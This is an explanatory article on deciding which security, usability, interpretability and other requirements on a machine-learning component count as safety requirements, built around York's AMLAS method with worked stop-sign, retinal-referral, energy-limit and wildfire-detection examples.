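# Which security, interpretability and usability requirements count as safety requirements for a machine-learning component

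## What makes a requirement on a machine-learning component a safety requirement?

A requirement is a statement of what a system or one of its parts must do or be like. Engineers usually sort requirements into two kinds. Functional requirements describe behaviour, for instance that a car's camera system must find stop signs. Quality requirements, which many textbooks call non-functional, describe how the system does its work, such as how secure and easy to use it is, how much energy it draws, and how well a person can understand why it gave an output (its interpretability).

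A machine-learning (ML) component has both functional and quality requirements. The component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules, and it consists of a trained ML model, which is a learned mathematical function, and the software that runs the model. A team that puts such a component into a car, a clinic or an aircraft has to decide which of its requirements are safety requirements. Whether a requirement is functional or quality does not determine whether it is a safety requirement. For example, finding stop signs matters to safety in a self-driving car but hardly at all in a program that counts road signs for a mapping company.

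### Safety belongs to the whole system

Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the whole system that can lead to people being harmed, such as a car passing a stop sign and entering a junction at speed. Safety requirements are meant to keep the system out of such states or to limit the risk when it enters one.

Safety requirements differ from statements of what the designers want. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, compares two requirements for an automated car. The ordinary one is that the car shall take the appropriate lane for its next turn. The safety requirement that an analyst might derive from it is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could cause a crash while meeting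 the first requirement. For Khlaaf, a system that does exactly what its makers intended may still be unsafe.

The same holds for components. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, treat safety as an emergent property that arises from the way parts, people and organisations interact, and note that accidents can happen when no component has failed. On this view, a responsible design needs component properties such as good benchmark scores and robustness to disturbed inputs, but they do not establish safety on their own. In one of the paper's cases, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the new 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in the MAX-8 in important ways that pilots were not told about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

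A requirement on an ML component is a safety requirement because of its link to a hazard, whatever its subject matter. For aviation, Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a performance requirement as safety-related if it traces to a higher-level safety objective or requirement and if violating it causes or contributes to a failure condition, the aviation term for a hazard. All other performance requirements are not safety-related. A limit on energy use would usually fall outside this definition, but it might fall inside for a drone that loses its collision detector when the battery runs low.

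### From hazard to model

The best-known method for tracing the link is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. The first two set the safety requirements, and the other four produce the model and the evidence about it. AMLAS covers only the ML component and comes under SACE, York's higher-level guidance for whole autonomous systems (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*).

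The chain from hazard to model runs as follows:

1. Safety engineers analyse the whole system, list its hazards, and work out how a wrong output from the ML component could contribute to each.
2. They write system safety requirements that control those risks, including how much risk is acceptable.
3. In Stage 1 they assign some of these to the component. An allocated safety requirement makes no reference to ML, and would read the same if conventional software did the job.
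4. In Stage 2 the team restates each allocated requirement as one or more ML safety requirements, against which developers can build and test a model.

The third step depends heavily on what surrounds the component. If a second, conventional sensor can catch the same error, the ML component's safety requirements may be less strict. Hawkins and colleagues note that in cancer screening, the allocation must account for how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the output. The same model can therefore have different safety requirements in two hospitals if the level of scrutiny differs.

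The fourth step can leave some requirements that nobody can test fully on the model alone. A response-time limit, for example, also depends on the hardware, so the team has to deal with it at the system level. Design work also brings up new requirements. If a team discovers that its model is adequate only when a sensor delivers data reliably, it has to record that assumption in the description of the operating environment or as a derived safety requirement. The method was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) keeps the translation step but says the component's requirements are likely to overlap with the system's, because the component and system are closely entwined.

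The AMLAS argument is weakest in its assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements to allocate. If analysts overlook a hazard, the later steps will produce no ML safety requirement for it, however carefully they are carried out. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis in which a new hazardous condition was discovered only during deployment: the model correctly classified a case as positive but under-annotated its map of the tissue. The discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis. A list of safety requirements is therefore provisional, since deployment can reveal hazards that the original analysis missed.

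### A worked case: the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues apply the chain to a detector of stop signs in video from a self-driving car's camera. The example is illustrative and doesn't describe a real vehicle, but it shows where the numbers in a safety requirement come from.

The most obvious hazard is a missed sign. The analysts first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The number of stop signs that a car meets in 1,000 miles then gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The camera delivers many frames of each sign, so the software that decides whether to brake has several chances to notice it, and the required detection rate per frame depends on the frame rate and on how that software combines frames. The distance at which detection must start depends on the car's top speed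 and its worst-case braking on a bad road. Two further hazards concern false alarms and misplaced signs. The result is three allocated requirements:

- The detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists shall be below 1% in each frame. A car that stops for no reason invites a rear-end collision.
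- The detector shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Otherwise the car may obey a sign meant for another road.

These figures mean little outside their systems. At an assumed 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would allow a false stop-sign detection about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the decision software does not brake in response to a single frame.

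Stage 2 turns the three requirements into something that an ML developer can measure. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score. Four metrics matter here:

- Recall is the share of real stop signs that the detector finds.
- Precision is the share of its reported stop signs that are real.
- Intersection over union compares the predicted box with the true one: the area that the two share, divided by the total area that they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and a detection counts as correct only above a chosen value.
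- Mean average precision combines the other three. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more signs but lets in more false alarms. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall in one number between 0 and 1, and the mean is taken over the classes of object.

The first ML safety requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second is that this minimum must be met across the listed conditions: rain and fog from none to high; glare from several angles; normal, bright and dark surroundings; signs up to 50% hidden; and sign damage from none to severe.

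A detector can reach the 0.90 threshold for average precision and still fail the safety requirements allocated to it. For example, one that never raised a false alarm but found only 90% of the signs would have an average precision of 0.90 and fail the 95% requirement. Intersection over union is a ratio of areas in the image, so the same overlap can correspond to different errors in metres depending on how far away the sign is. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask the team to justify the 0.90 threshold by showing that the three allocated requirements are satisfied, which includes calculating real distances from the video images.

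Paterson and colleagues do not carry out the arithmetic behind their 95%. Pai does it for a close relative, a detector that looks for No Entry signs at an airport and warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in no more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector sees 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms a sign when at least 6 of them contain a detection. The component therefore fails when it misses the sign in 7 or more images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of each other, then

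P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed over *i* = 7 to 12.

This equals 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin by setting the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005. The model therefore needs a false negative rate of at most 0.1, or a recall of at least 0.9. The system can meet its target even though this permitted miss rate is 500 times higher than the target failure probability.

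It can do so only if the misses are independent. Pai offers a justification for assuming this, but consecutive images of one sign share the same fog and glare. If, in the extreme case, all 12 images succeeded or failed together, the component would miss the sign in one taxi operation out of ten. The target also depends on the setting. Because the pilots are still the main protection against entering a restricted area, the assessment rates a failure of the alert as minor.

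### Why performance and robustness always count

Hawkins and colleagues require every set of ML safety requirements to include performance and robustness. Performance is how well the model does on measured tasks. Robustness is how well it maintains that performance when inputs differ from its training data, for example because of a flooded road or a failing sensor.

A team cannot measure risk directly on a model, but it can measure how often the outputs are wrong, and wrong outputs are usually how an ML component contributes to a hazard. Any safety requirement allocated to the component will therefore imply some limit on wrong outputs. A limit that holds only on inputs resembling the training data gives little assurance on the road, so the team also needs the second requirement. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the disturbances a team tests against should reflect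 how the system is actually used.

An accuracy figure counts as a safety requirement only if it concerns outputs that the hazard analysis identified. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but plain accuracy counts each as one error. AMLAS does not include security, usability and interpretability requirements automatically, but only where the team can link them to safety in the particular case.

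### What follows from the label

The decision matters in practice because it affects the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Under AMLAS, the team draws this argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format. The team splits a top-level claim, such as "the detector meets its allocated safety requirements", into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The diagram also shows the assumptions and context on which the claims depend.

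Each ML safety requirement becomes a claim in that diagram that somebody has to support. Hawkins and colleagues call for at least one verification activity per requirement, with enough independence from the developers and test data they have not seen. Safety requirements also lead to data requirements. The weather, lighting and damage levels listed for the stop-sign detector make 1,728 combinations, and Paterson and colleagues ask for samples of every viable one. A team that labels everything a safety requirement has to do this work for every property on its list, including some that nobody knows how to measure.

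Developers first find the candidate models that meet all the safety requirements, and then choose among them by weighing their other requirements, which are negotiable. Paterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm's energy use, which a developer must consider but which AMLAS leaves out unless it affects operational safety. If a hospital relies on its radiologists to catch a model's errors by reading its explanations, but the team has recorded interpretability as a preference, a later engineer could swap in a slightly more accurate model that offers no explanations. Every claim in the component's safety case would still formally hold, although the radiologists could no longer catch errors this way.

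## What does the AMLAS rule say, and how should it be read?

Whether that hospital should have recorded its explanations as a safety requirement depends on how the team reads four passages in Stage 2 of AMLAS. The passages describe the link between a requirement and safety differently, and in some cases the wording changes the answer.

### The four passages

Hawkins and colleagues expect a component to have many kinds of requirement. They narrow down which ones can be ML safety requirements in four places:

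- The main text of Stage 2 limits ML safety requirements to those that "impact the operational safety of the system".
- Note 7, an explanatory note beneath it, concerns other types of requirement "such as security or usability". These should become ML safety requirements only if the behaviours or constraints in them "influence the safety criticality of the ML output".
- The same note goes on to "soft constraints" such as interpretability, which are properties that should hold but are hard to state as a number. They may be crucial to whether people accept a component, especially in a socio-technical system, where results depend on people and organisations as well as on technology. Any soft constraint on the list of ML safety requirements must be "clearly linked to safety outcomes".
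- Strategy S2.2 is a step in the argument diagram for Stage 2. It divides the claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements into a separate claim for each type of requirement. The diagram has branches for performance and robustness, and a diamond shows that the team may have to add more. Hawkins and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible addition where it is "relevant to the system safety requirements".

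These tests will often give the same result, but not always. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements* that one project may need to explain accidents after they occur, for legal reasons, while another may need to predict a model's behaviour because it cannot permit any accident. A record that helps investigators reconstruct a car crash does not make that journey any safer, so a strict reader of "operational safety" could leave it out. But if the investigation leads to a repair, the record is linked to later safety outcomes, which is the test the note sets for soft constraints.

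The test in S2.2 has a different gap, because it depends on the hazard analysis being complete. If the analysts never considered that a clinician might misread the output, interpretability will not be relevant to any of the system safety requirements.

### What "only if" leaves open

"Only if" sets a necessary but not sufficient condition. A usability requirement cannot be an ML safety requirement if it does not influence the safety criticality of the output, but having that influence does not necessarily make it one. The same is true of the limit in the main text and the condition on soft constraints.

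A requirement can be a safety requirement of the system without being an *ML* safety requirement, because Stage 2 concerns only the ML model. For example, the size of a warning on a clinician's screen may matter a great deal for safety, but training the model can't change it, so it belongs with the safety requirements for the interface.

The obligation to include a requirement comes from another sentence in Stage 2, which states that teams "shall" define ML safety requirements that control the risk from the component's identified contributions to hazards. Hawkins and colleagues reserve "shall" for required elements of the guidance and use notes only to clarify. The limit in the main text uses the weaker "should", and the conditions on security, usability and soft constraints appear only in Note 7. If a hazard analysis finds that unexplained outputs contribute to a hazard, the team has to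 control that risk somewhere, and Note 7 does not remove that obligation.

### Three readings of Note 7

The note does not define "safety criticality". A natural definition is how far an error in an output can contribute to a hazard, given the system and its surroundings. Even so, there are at least three ways to read the condition:

- Under an *output reading*, a requirement counts if it changes the output itself. A security requirement that stops an attacker from altering camera images would count, because an altered image can produce a wrong output.
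- Under a *consequence reading*, a requirement also counts if it changes how much harm an output error can do. A requirement that helps a person to notice errors would count.
- Under a *system-risk reading*, a requirement counts if it changes the risk of the whole system by any path, including what a person does with a correct output.

One example of the difference is a system from the AI company DeepMind, which Hawkins and colleagues discuss. The system examines retinal scans and sorts patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation-only referrals. As part of its processing, it produces a segmentation map, an image that divides the scan into regions. Clinicians can use this map to understand the reason for a referral.

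Suppose that a clinic removes the map from the screen. The model's referrals stay exactly the same, but the clinicians may act on them differently. Let *e* be the share of referrals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong referrals that clinicians catch and correct, and *o* the share of correct referrals that clinicians wrongly override. Then

P(wrong decision) = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model is wrong in 4% of cases. With the map, clinicians catch half of the errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct referrals. Without it, they catch a quarter of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct referrals. The share of wrong decisions is about 3% with the map and about 5% without it.

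On the output reading, the map cannot be a safety requirement, because *e* is still 4%. On the consequence reading it can, because the errors that get past the clinicians have risen from 2% to 3% of all cases. It can also be one on the system-risk reading, which also counts the correct referrals that clinicians override. Those have risen from about 1% to about 2%. A map that only helped clinicians to accept correct referrals, and did nothing to expose wrong ones, could be a safety requirement only on the system-risk reading.

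A map might instead make a wrong referral look convincing, which would lower *c*. Explanations would still be a safety matter under the two broader readings, but the right requirement might then be to show fewer of them.

### Which reading fits the text

The output reading fits badly because it would exclude interpretability in nearly every case, so the condition on soft constraints and the open branch of S2.2 would almost never apply. It would also include too much, because a limit on cost or energy use can lead developers to choose a smaller model with different outputs, and not every such limit should count as a safety requirement.

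It also depends on what the team counts as an output. If the segmentation map is one of the component's outputs, then removing it changes the output. The choice matters because, in the prostate cancer system that Paterson and colleagues describe, the label was correct and the hazard came from the tissue map that accompanied it. A team therefore needs to list everything its component passes to people or other software before it applies Note 7.

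The consequence reading is closest to the note's literal words and has support elsewhere in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues want the allocation of safety requirements to reflect any human oversight or fallback, along with problems such as automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs. If a team accepts a lower detection rate because a clinician will check the results, whatever the clinician needs for that check becomes part of the safety argument.

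The system-risk reading fits the main text best, since the limit there concerns the safety of the system and not just of the output. Notes only clarify the main text, so there is a good case for preferring this reading where the two differ. One passage counts against it, because Hawkins and colleagues say that the system safety process should describe the output's contribution to hazards as concrete failure conditions, which suggests that they mostly had wrong outputs in mind. But they also say that safety requirements must guard against any emergent behaviour of the component that may contribute to a hazard.

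Almost any property can affect a system's risk by some path, so the system-risk reading is too broad on its own. The demand for a clear link makes it usable, because the team has to name each step of whatever path it relies on. In the eye clinic, for example, the model might mark an urgent case as routine. The map shows damage that does not fit a routine referral, the clinician notices and changes the referral, and the patient receives treatment in time. If the clinic's staff never see the map, or have no authority to change a referral, the link is broken and the map is not a safety requirement there.

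### How York's wording has changed

Interpretability was more firmly established in York's work before AMLAS. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues listed four desirable properties of a model: good performance, robustness, interpretability and reusability. They considered the first three most relevant to safety assurance. Their example argument included a claim that the model was sufficiently interpretable, supported by three further claims: that the team had specified the interpretability requirements correctly, that training had produced a model transparent enough to support them, and that an evaluation had shown that the model met them. Interpretability was therefore a standard part of the argument, with no separate test of whether it mattered to safety in the case at hand.

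The 2021 guidance added that test but does not apply it consistently. In the verification stage, Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "safety-related" property without repeating the condition. They suggest that a team might show users the retinal system's maps without the diagnosis, to check whether people can interpret them. A team that does add interpretability to S2.2 can draw on earlier work from York, *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020), which provides a reusable argument structure for it.

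The 2025 journal version by Paterson and colleagues still includes only requirements that affect operational safety, but it illustrates this limit with an algorithm's energy use instead of security, usability or interpretability. The text on the argument diagram mentions only performance and robustness. Interpretability appears later, among the practical qualities that developers want in a model. The team should show that design decisions made for these wider reasons do not stop the model from meeting the safety requirements. This is a clear change from 2020, when interpretability was part of the safety argument. But it should not be read as a formal demotion, because the same list of practical qualities includes performance and robustness, which remain compulsory.

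None of York's later publications replaces Note 7. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts Stage 2 and refers readers to the 2021 document for the details. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds healthcare considerations that teams should review alongside AMLAS. The web page of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, still offers the methodology for download and mentions no revised edition.

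*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey co-written by the lead author of AMLAS, is in tension with the rule. In describing what a safety requirement specification for ML should contain, it calls interpretability and fairness "critical", without making this conditional on safety outcomes. The remark summarises a literature and does not amend the method, so Note 7 still stands. But a team that read only the survey would list interpretability by default, without first looking for the link to safety outcomes that AMLAS requires.

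Shahbeigi and Hawkins also acknowledge that AMLAS lacks detailed guidance on defining ML safety requirements and criteria for assessing them. That would explain why Note 7 is so open to interpretation.

### The case for a narrow set

A narrow set of safety requirements keeps the evidence focused on hazards. Paterson and colleagues cite a safety argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires, which centred on two hazards: missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. A reviewer can trace each hazard through the data, the model and the tests. If the argument also covered ease of use and energy consumption, the reviewer would have more claims to read and less reason to think that each one mattered.

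The worked example in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* shows how easily a list of safety requirements can take in other requirements. The example lists three for a delivery vehicle. The vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep its probability of hitting an obstacle low. The collision requirement protects staff, who face a risk when they recover a damaged vehicle. The limit on unsafe zones protects the cargo. The energy requirement looks like a target for completing missions, and the paper names no harm that follows from missing it. Some definitions of safety include damage to property, which would cover the cargo, but the energy requirement would still need a link to a hazard.

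Ten requirements with clear links to hazards are easier to defend than three without them, so a long list does not by itself dilute the argument. Each requirement still needs a clear link to a hazard.

A more serious argument for narrowness is that developers have to reject any model that fails a safety requirement, however good it is in other ways. Return to the eye clinic, where the model with a map led to wrong decisions in about 3% of cases. Suppose that another model offers no map but is wrong in only 1% of cases. Even if clinicians catch just a quarter of its errors and override 2% of its correct referrals, wrong decisions fall to about 2.7%. A safety requirement for a map would rule out the slightly safer option. (This treats all wrong decisions as equally harmful, which a real analysis would not do.)

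This is a good reason not to demand interpretability for its own sake, but the safety analysis should still consider it. The comparison depends on *c* and *o*, which the team will not measure if it has decided in advance that only the model's accuracy matters. It would be better to set the safety requirement for the model and the clinician together, such as wrong decisions in no more than 3% of cases. The model with a map and the more accurate model without one would both pass, but the original model with its map removed would fail. The team could then require a map only if the chosen design relied on it.

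### The case against a narrow set

A narrow set of safety requirements can miss hazards that arise from several properties combined. Note 7 can lead a team to examine each requirement separately. A slow display, a vague explanation and an occasional wrong output might each seem tolerable, but a tired clinician who meets all three at once might wrongly send a patient home. If usability, interpretability and accuracy are in separate documents with different owners, nobody may be responsible for considering the combination.

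York assigns this job to the whole-system analysis in SACE. As Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe it, a team using SACE identifies hazardous scenarios for the entire system, writes safety requirements to address them, and breaks these requirements down level by level to the components. In principle, one of the scenarios includes the tired clinician, and the resulting requirements can include a clearer explanation.

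A narrow set of ML safety requirements works only if somebody does the system-level analysis well. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that ML developers often give too little thought to safety as a property of the whole system. They blame an overemphasis on technology and unclear system boundaries, and note that in healthcare people rarely define the boundaries between systems, services and care pathways. A narrow set is therefore safest in organisations with a mature safety process, and riskiest in those that treat the ML component's safety case as the only safety work needed.

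The other danger is that a team that has decided interpretability is not a safety requirement may sacrifice it for lower cost or greater speed. The safeguard in the journal version does not help much here, because it only stops wider design choices from undermining the safety requirements, which would not include interpretability.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a property may contribute to safety without being a requirement on the finished model. Explanations can serve as evidence during development, for instance by showing that a model has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of a disease. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable for assuring safety in healthcare but not sufficient by themselves. A team can use explanations this way without listing interpretability as a safety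 requirement.

AMLAS also partly guards against careless exclusions. Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to use justification J2.1, in the Stage 2 argument diagram, to defend the scope of its ML safety requirements and to say which allocated requirements they do not fully cover. But J2.1 covers only requirements already allocated to the component, and does not require a list of the candidates the team rejected. A team that wants later engineers to know why it left out interpretability has to record the reason, along with the assumption the decision depends on, such as that no clinician relies on the explanations to catch errors.

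## How is a candidate requirement tested, step by step?

A team that accepts Note 7 still needs a way to apply it to a particular requirement. Hawkins and colleagues describe how to develop ML safety requirements (Activity 3 of AMLAS) and how to validate them (Activity 4), but they do not give a test for a candidate whose status is in doubt. The nine steps below are such a test, assembled from the two activities. York has not published them in this form, and the first five involve more interpretation than the last four.

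1. State the requirement precisely enough that two people would agree on whether the component had met it. "The detector shall be efficient" is too vague, but "the detector shall use no more than 10 watts on average" will do.
2. Suppose that the component violates the requirement while everything around it works as designed.
3. Trace the effect to the component's output, or to what people and other software do with that output.
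4. Look for a hazard at the end of the trace. The team should check the hazards it already knows about, but also ask whether the trace leads to a dangerous state that nobody has listed. Then it should repeat the exercise, this time supposing that the component satisfies the requirement.
5. Decide where the requirement belongs. It belongs to the model if developers can meet and test it on the model alone, to the component if it also depends on the processor or the software that runs the model, and to the wider system if it depends on other equipment or on people. If no hazard turned up, it stays outside the safety case, with the ordinary product requirements.
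6. Give the requirement a measurable criterion, with a threshold that follows from how often the hazard may occur.
7. Validate it. Domain experts can review whether a component that met the requirement would really keep the system safe. Alternatively, the team can simulate a system that obeys the requirement and watch what happens in a range of scenarios. A stand-in that makes errors at exactly the permitted rate would be enough to show whether that rate is tolerable.
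8. Record the justification, including the reason for any exclusion.
9. Send new failure modes back to the analysts responsible for the system's hazards, who may have to change a risk rating.

A candidate that leads to no hazard can skip the criterion and the validation, but the team still has to record why.

### Three relations between a requirement and a hazard

The fourth step considers both violation and satisfaction because Note 7 does not. The note admits requirements that "influence" the safety criticality of an output, without specifying the direction of the influence. There are three possibilities:

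- Violating the requirement contributes to a hazard. If a stop-sign detector finds too few signs, the car will drive through junctions. This is a safety requirement.
- Satisfying the requirement contributes to a hazard. This is not a safety requirement, but the team needs a new safety requirement to limit what developers may do to satisfy it.
- Neither violating nor satisfying it contributes to a hazard. The company may want to reuse the detector's code in another product, for example. This requirement stays outside the safety case.

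Sometimes a system is dangerous whether it violates a requirement or satisfies it. For example, a limit on false alarms prevents needless braking, but developers can meet it by raising the detector's confidence threshold, which makes the car miss more real signs. The team therefore needs to limit both false alarms and missed signs. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

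### A worked case: an energy limit

Suppose the makers of the stop-sign detector want it to use no more than 10 watts on average, to preserve an electric car's range. The 80-metre distance and the 95% per-frame detection rate come from the original stop-sign case, but the other figures in this example are invented.

If the detector exceeds the limit, the car's range falls slightly. This is not a hazard as long as the power supply has spare capacity, and the team should record that condition as an assumption.

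Satisfying the limit is more of a problem. Developers could save energy by training a smaller model. If that model missed too many signs, it would fail the existing tests for the 95% requirement. But developers could also run the same model on fewer frames per second. It would still find the sign in 95% of the frames it processed, so it would pass the test even though the car had fewer chances to detect each sign.

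To see how much this matters, take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is

20² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 57 metres.

If detection starts at 80 metres, the car has 23 metres, or about 1.1 seconds, in which to confirm the sign. At 30 frames per second it can count on 34 frames, but at 5 frames per second it can count on only 5. Suppose that the car brakes once the detector has found the sign in five frames. At the lower rate it needs a detection in every frame, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the frames are independent. The same calculation for other frame rates gives:

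| Frames per second | Frames available | Chance of confirming the sign too late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | negligible |
| 10 | 11 | 0.00002% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.003% |
| 6 | 6 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 23% |

If the tolerable failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the detector would need to process at least 8 frames per second. This minimum is a safety requirement, although the energy limit that led to it is not. If the detector cannot meet both, the team can relax the energy limit or find a more efficient processor, but it cannot lower the minimum frame rate without changing something else about the car.

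The minimum frame rate is very sensitive to speed. At 22 metres per second, the car needs about 69 metres to stop and has only half a second to confirm the sign, so the minimum rises to 19 frames per second. The requirement therefore has to specify the top speed it assumes. The calculation also ignores the delay between confirming the sign and applying the brakes, which would raise the minimum further.

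As with the airport sign detector, the result depends on the frames being independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the failure rate would be 5% at every frame rate in the table, and a faster processor would not help. Pai accepts this kind of assumption for setting a requirement but not for verifying it, so the team has to test the component on correlated images even if it assumed independence when choosing the threshold.

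Like other response-time limits, the frame-rate requirement applies to the component, because frame rate depends on the processor as well as the model. A developer could check the 95% detection rate on stored images using any computer, but would have to measure the frame rate on the car's hardware.

### What two published projects included and left out

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a research system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, an ML component checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The component also rejects images that look too different from the training data. A workshop identified two hazards: failing to brake for a pedestrian, and braking when there is no pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Failing to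 brake carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

ACTIONS, the wildfire project that Paterson and colleagues cite, uses small satellites to detect fires and alert emergency services. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) starts from four system safety requirements. The service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, find 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service.

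The two projects handled timing differently. The ACTIONS team allocated three of the four requirements to the ML component but kept the three-hour limit at the system level, because it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how quickly the alert reaches the ground. Borg and colleagues listed a minimum of 10 frames per second as an ML requirement, but they checked it by running the whole system in the simulator. They tested their other five performance requirements on the model. The frame rate in the energy example is treated the same way as theirs.

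But the satellite component has its own time limit. It has to process an image every five seconds to keep up as the satellite moves over the ground at about 7 kilometres per second. A slower component would fall behind, and a fire in an unprocessed image might go unnoticed. By the steps above, the five-second limit is therefore a safety requirement on the component, even though the three-hour limit belongs to the system. The figure appears in the rationale for the ML safety requirements but is not listed as one. The team ran the model on the intended flight hardware in a simulated pass, which is the right place to check the limit.

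Both projects also had to consider what people would do with the output. In the wildfire paper, Hawkins and colleagues say false alarms could become hazardous by drawing firefighters away from real fires, or by annoying operators so much that they start to ignore genuine alerts or even turn the system off. The team could control the annoyance, which might look like a usability problem, with an ordinary performance requirement of no more than 52 false alarms a month.

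The limit of 52 false alarms a month is less convincing, because it comes from national data and the team planned to deploy only in Oregon. NASA's fire-alert service detects about 5,000 wildfires a month across the United States, of which about 52, or 1%, are false positives. The same number of false alarms would presumably be a much larger share of alerts in a single state, and could cause the annoyance that the limit is meant to prevent. Expert reviewers should look for this kind of mismatch when they validate a requirement.

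Some errors were easier to handle outside the model. The ACTIONS team accepted that its model could not distinguish an uncontrolled fire from a deliberate one, and that it would raise alerts for other sources of intense heat. According to the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, the team therefore sent a compressed image with the text alert, so that an expert on the ground could judge whether anyone needed to respond. The image is a safety measure in the wider system and adds no requirements for training the model.

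A requirement to send the full image, however, would help the expert judge each alert but could delay the alerts behind it. A full image takes up about 20 megabytes and a text alert only 5 kilobytes. By the wildfire paper's estimate, a satellite could transmit about 30 full images in an eight-minute pass over its ground station, while 30 text alerts would take about a tenth of a second.

The same project also produces maps of burnt areas for commercial customers. The team treated these maps as not safety-critical, because errors in them pose no direct threat to human life, and applied a lighter version of AMLAS. For example, the same people prepared the training data and the verification data, which the full method would not allow. Treating the maps as not safety-critical is sound for their stated use, but the team would have to repeat the trace if a fire service began using them to decide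 where residents could safely return.

### When an exclusion rests on scope instead of a hazard

Borg and colleagues rated ten quality characteristics as low, medium or high priority for SMIRK. The ratings apply to the whole development project and are not a list of safety requirements, but the reasons for them can be compared with the steps above.

Security received a low priority because the project followed the safety standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so the low priority reflects its scope rather than an assessment of whether attacks could cause hazards. An attacker who made pedestrians invisible to the camera would cause one of the two hazards the workshop identified. A hazard analysis that included attackers would therefore have brought some security requirements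 into the safety case.

Usability was also a low priority, since SMIRK works in the background and has no interface for the driver. Even without an interface, usability could still affect safety. The hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, but that rating would be too optimistic if drivers came to trust SMIRK and paid less attention to the road.

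Borg and colleagues gave interpretability a medium priority. They were thinking of an assessor reading the safety case, not a driver, and SMIRK's models do not explain their outputs. Interpretability influenced the choice of a simple metric for comparing predicted and true boxes but did not lead to an ML safety requirement. This is consistent with the AMLAS rule, because no driver or software relies on an explanation when the car brakes.

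Fairness was a high priority and is clearly linked to a hazard, since a detector that worked less well on children would miss more of them. Borg and colleagues required training data balanced by gender and age, planned separate tests for men, women and children, and required the component to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The ethical concern thus became a robustness requirement and a set of data requirements in the safety case. The simulator limited these measures because all the children in its catalogue were boys.

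### How far does AMLAS guide the choice?

AMLAS gives a team an order of work and some useful examples, but much less help with choosing thresholds. SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS document. Borg and colleagues then used a feasibility analysis and system tests to check that the figure worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of missed pedestrians.

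They also found that a standard metric may not match the hazard it is supposed to represent. In their model tests, a predicted box counts as a false positive if it overlaps too little with the true box. Some of these boxes contained a pedestrian but were too large or too small. Braking would have been correct in those cases, so these errors would not have caused ghost braking.

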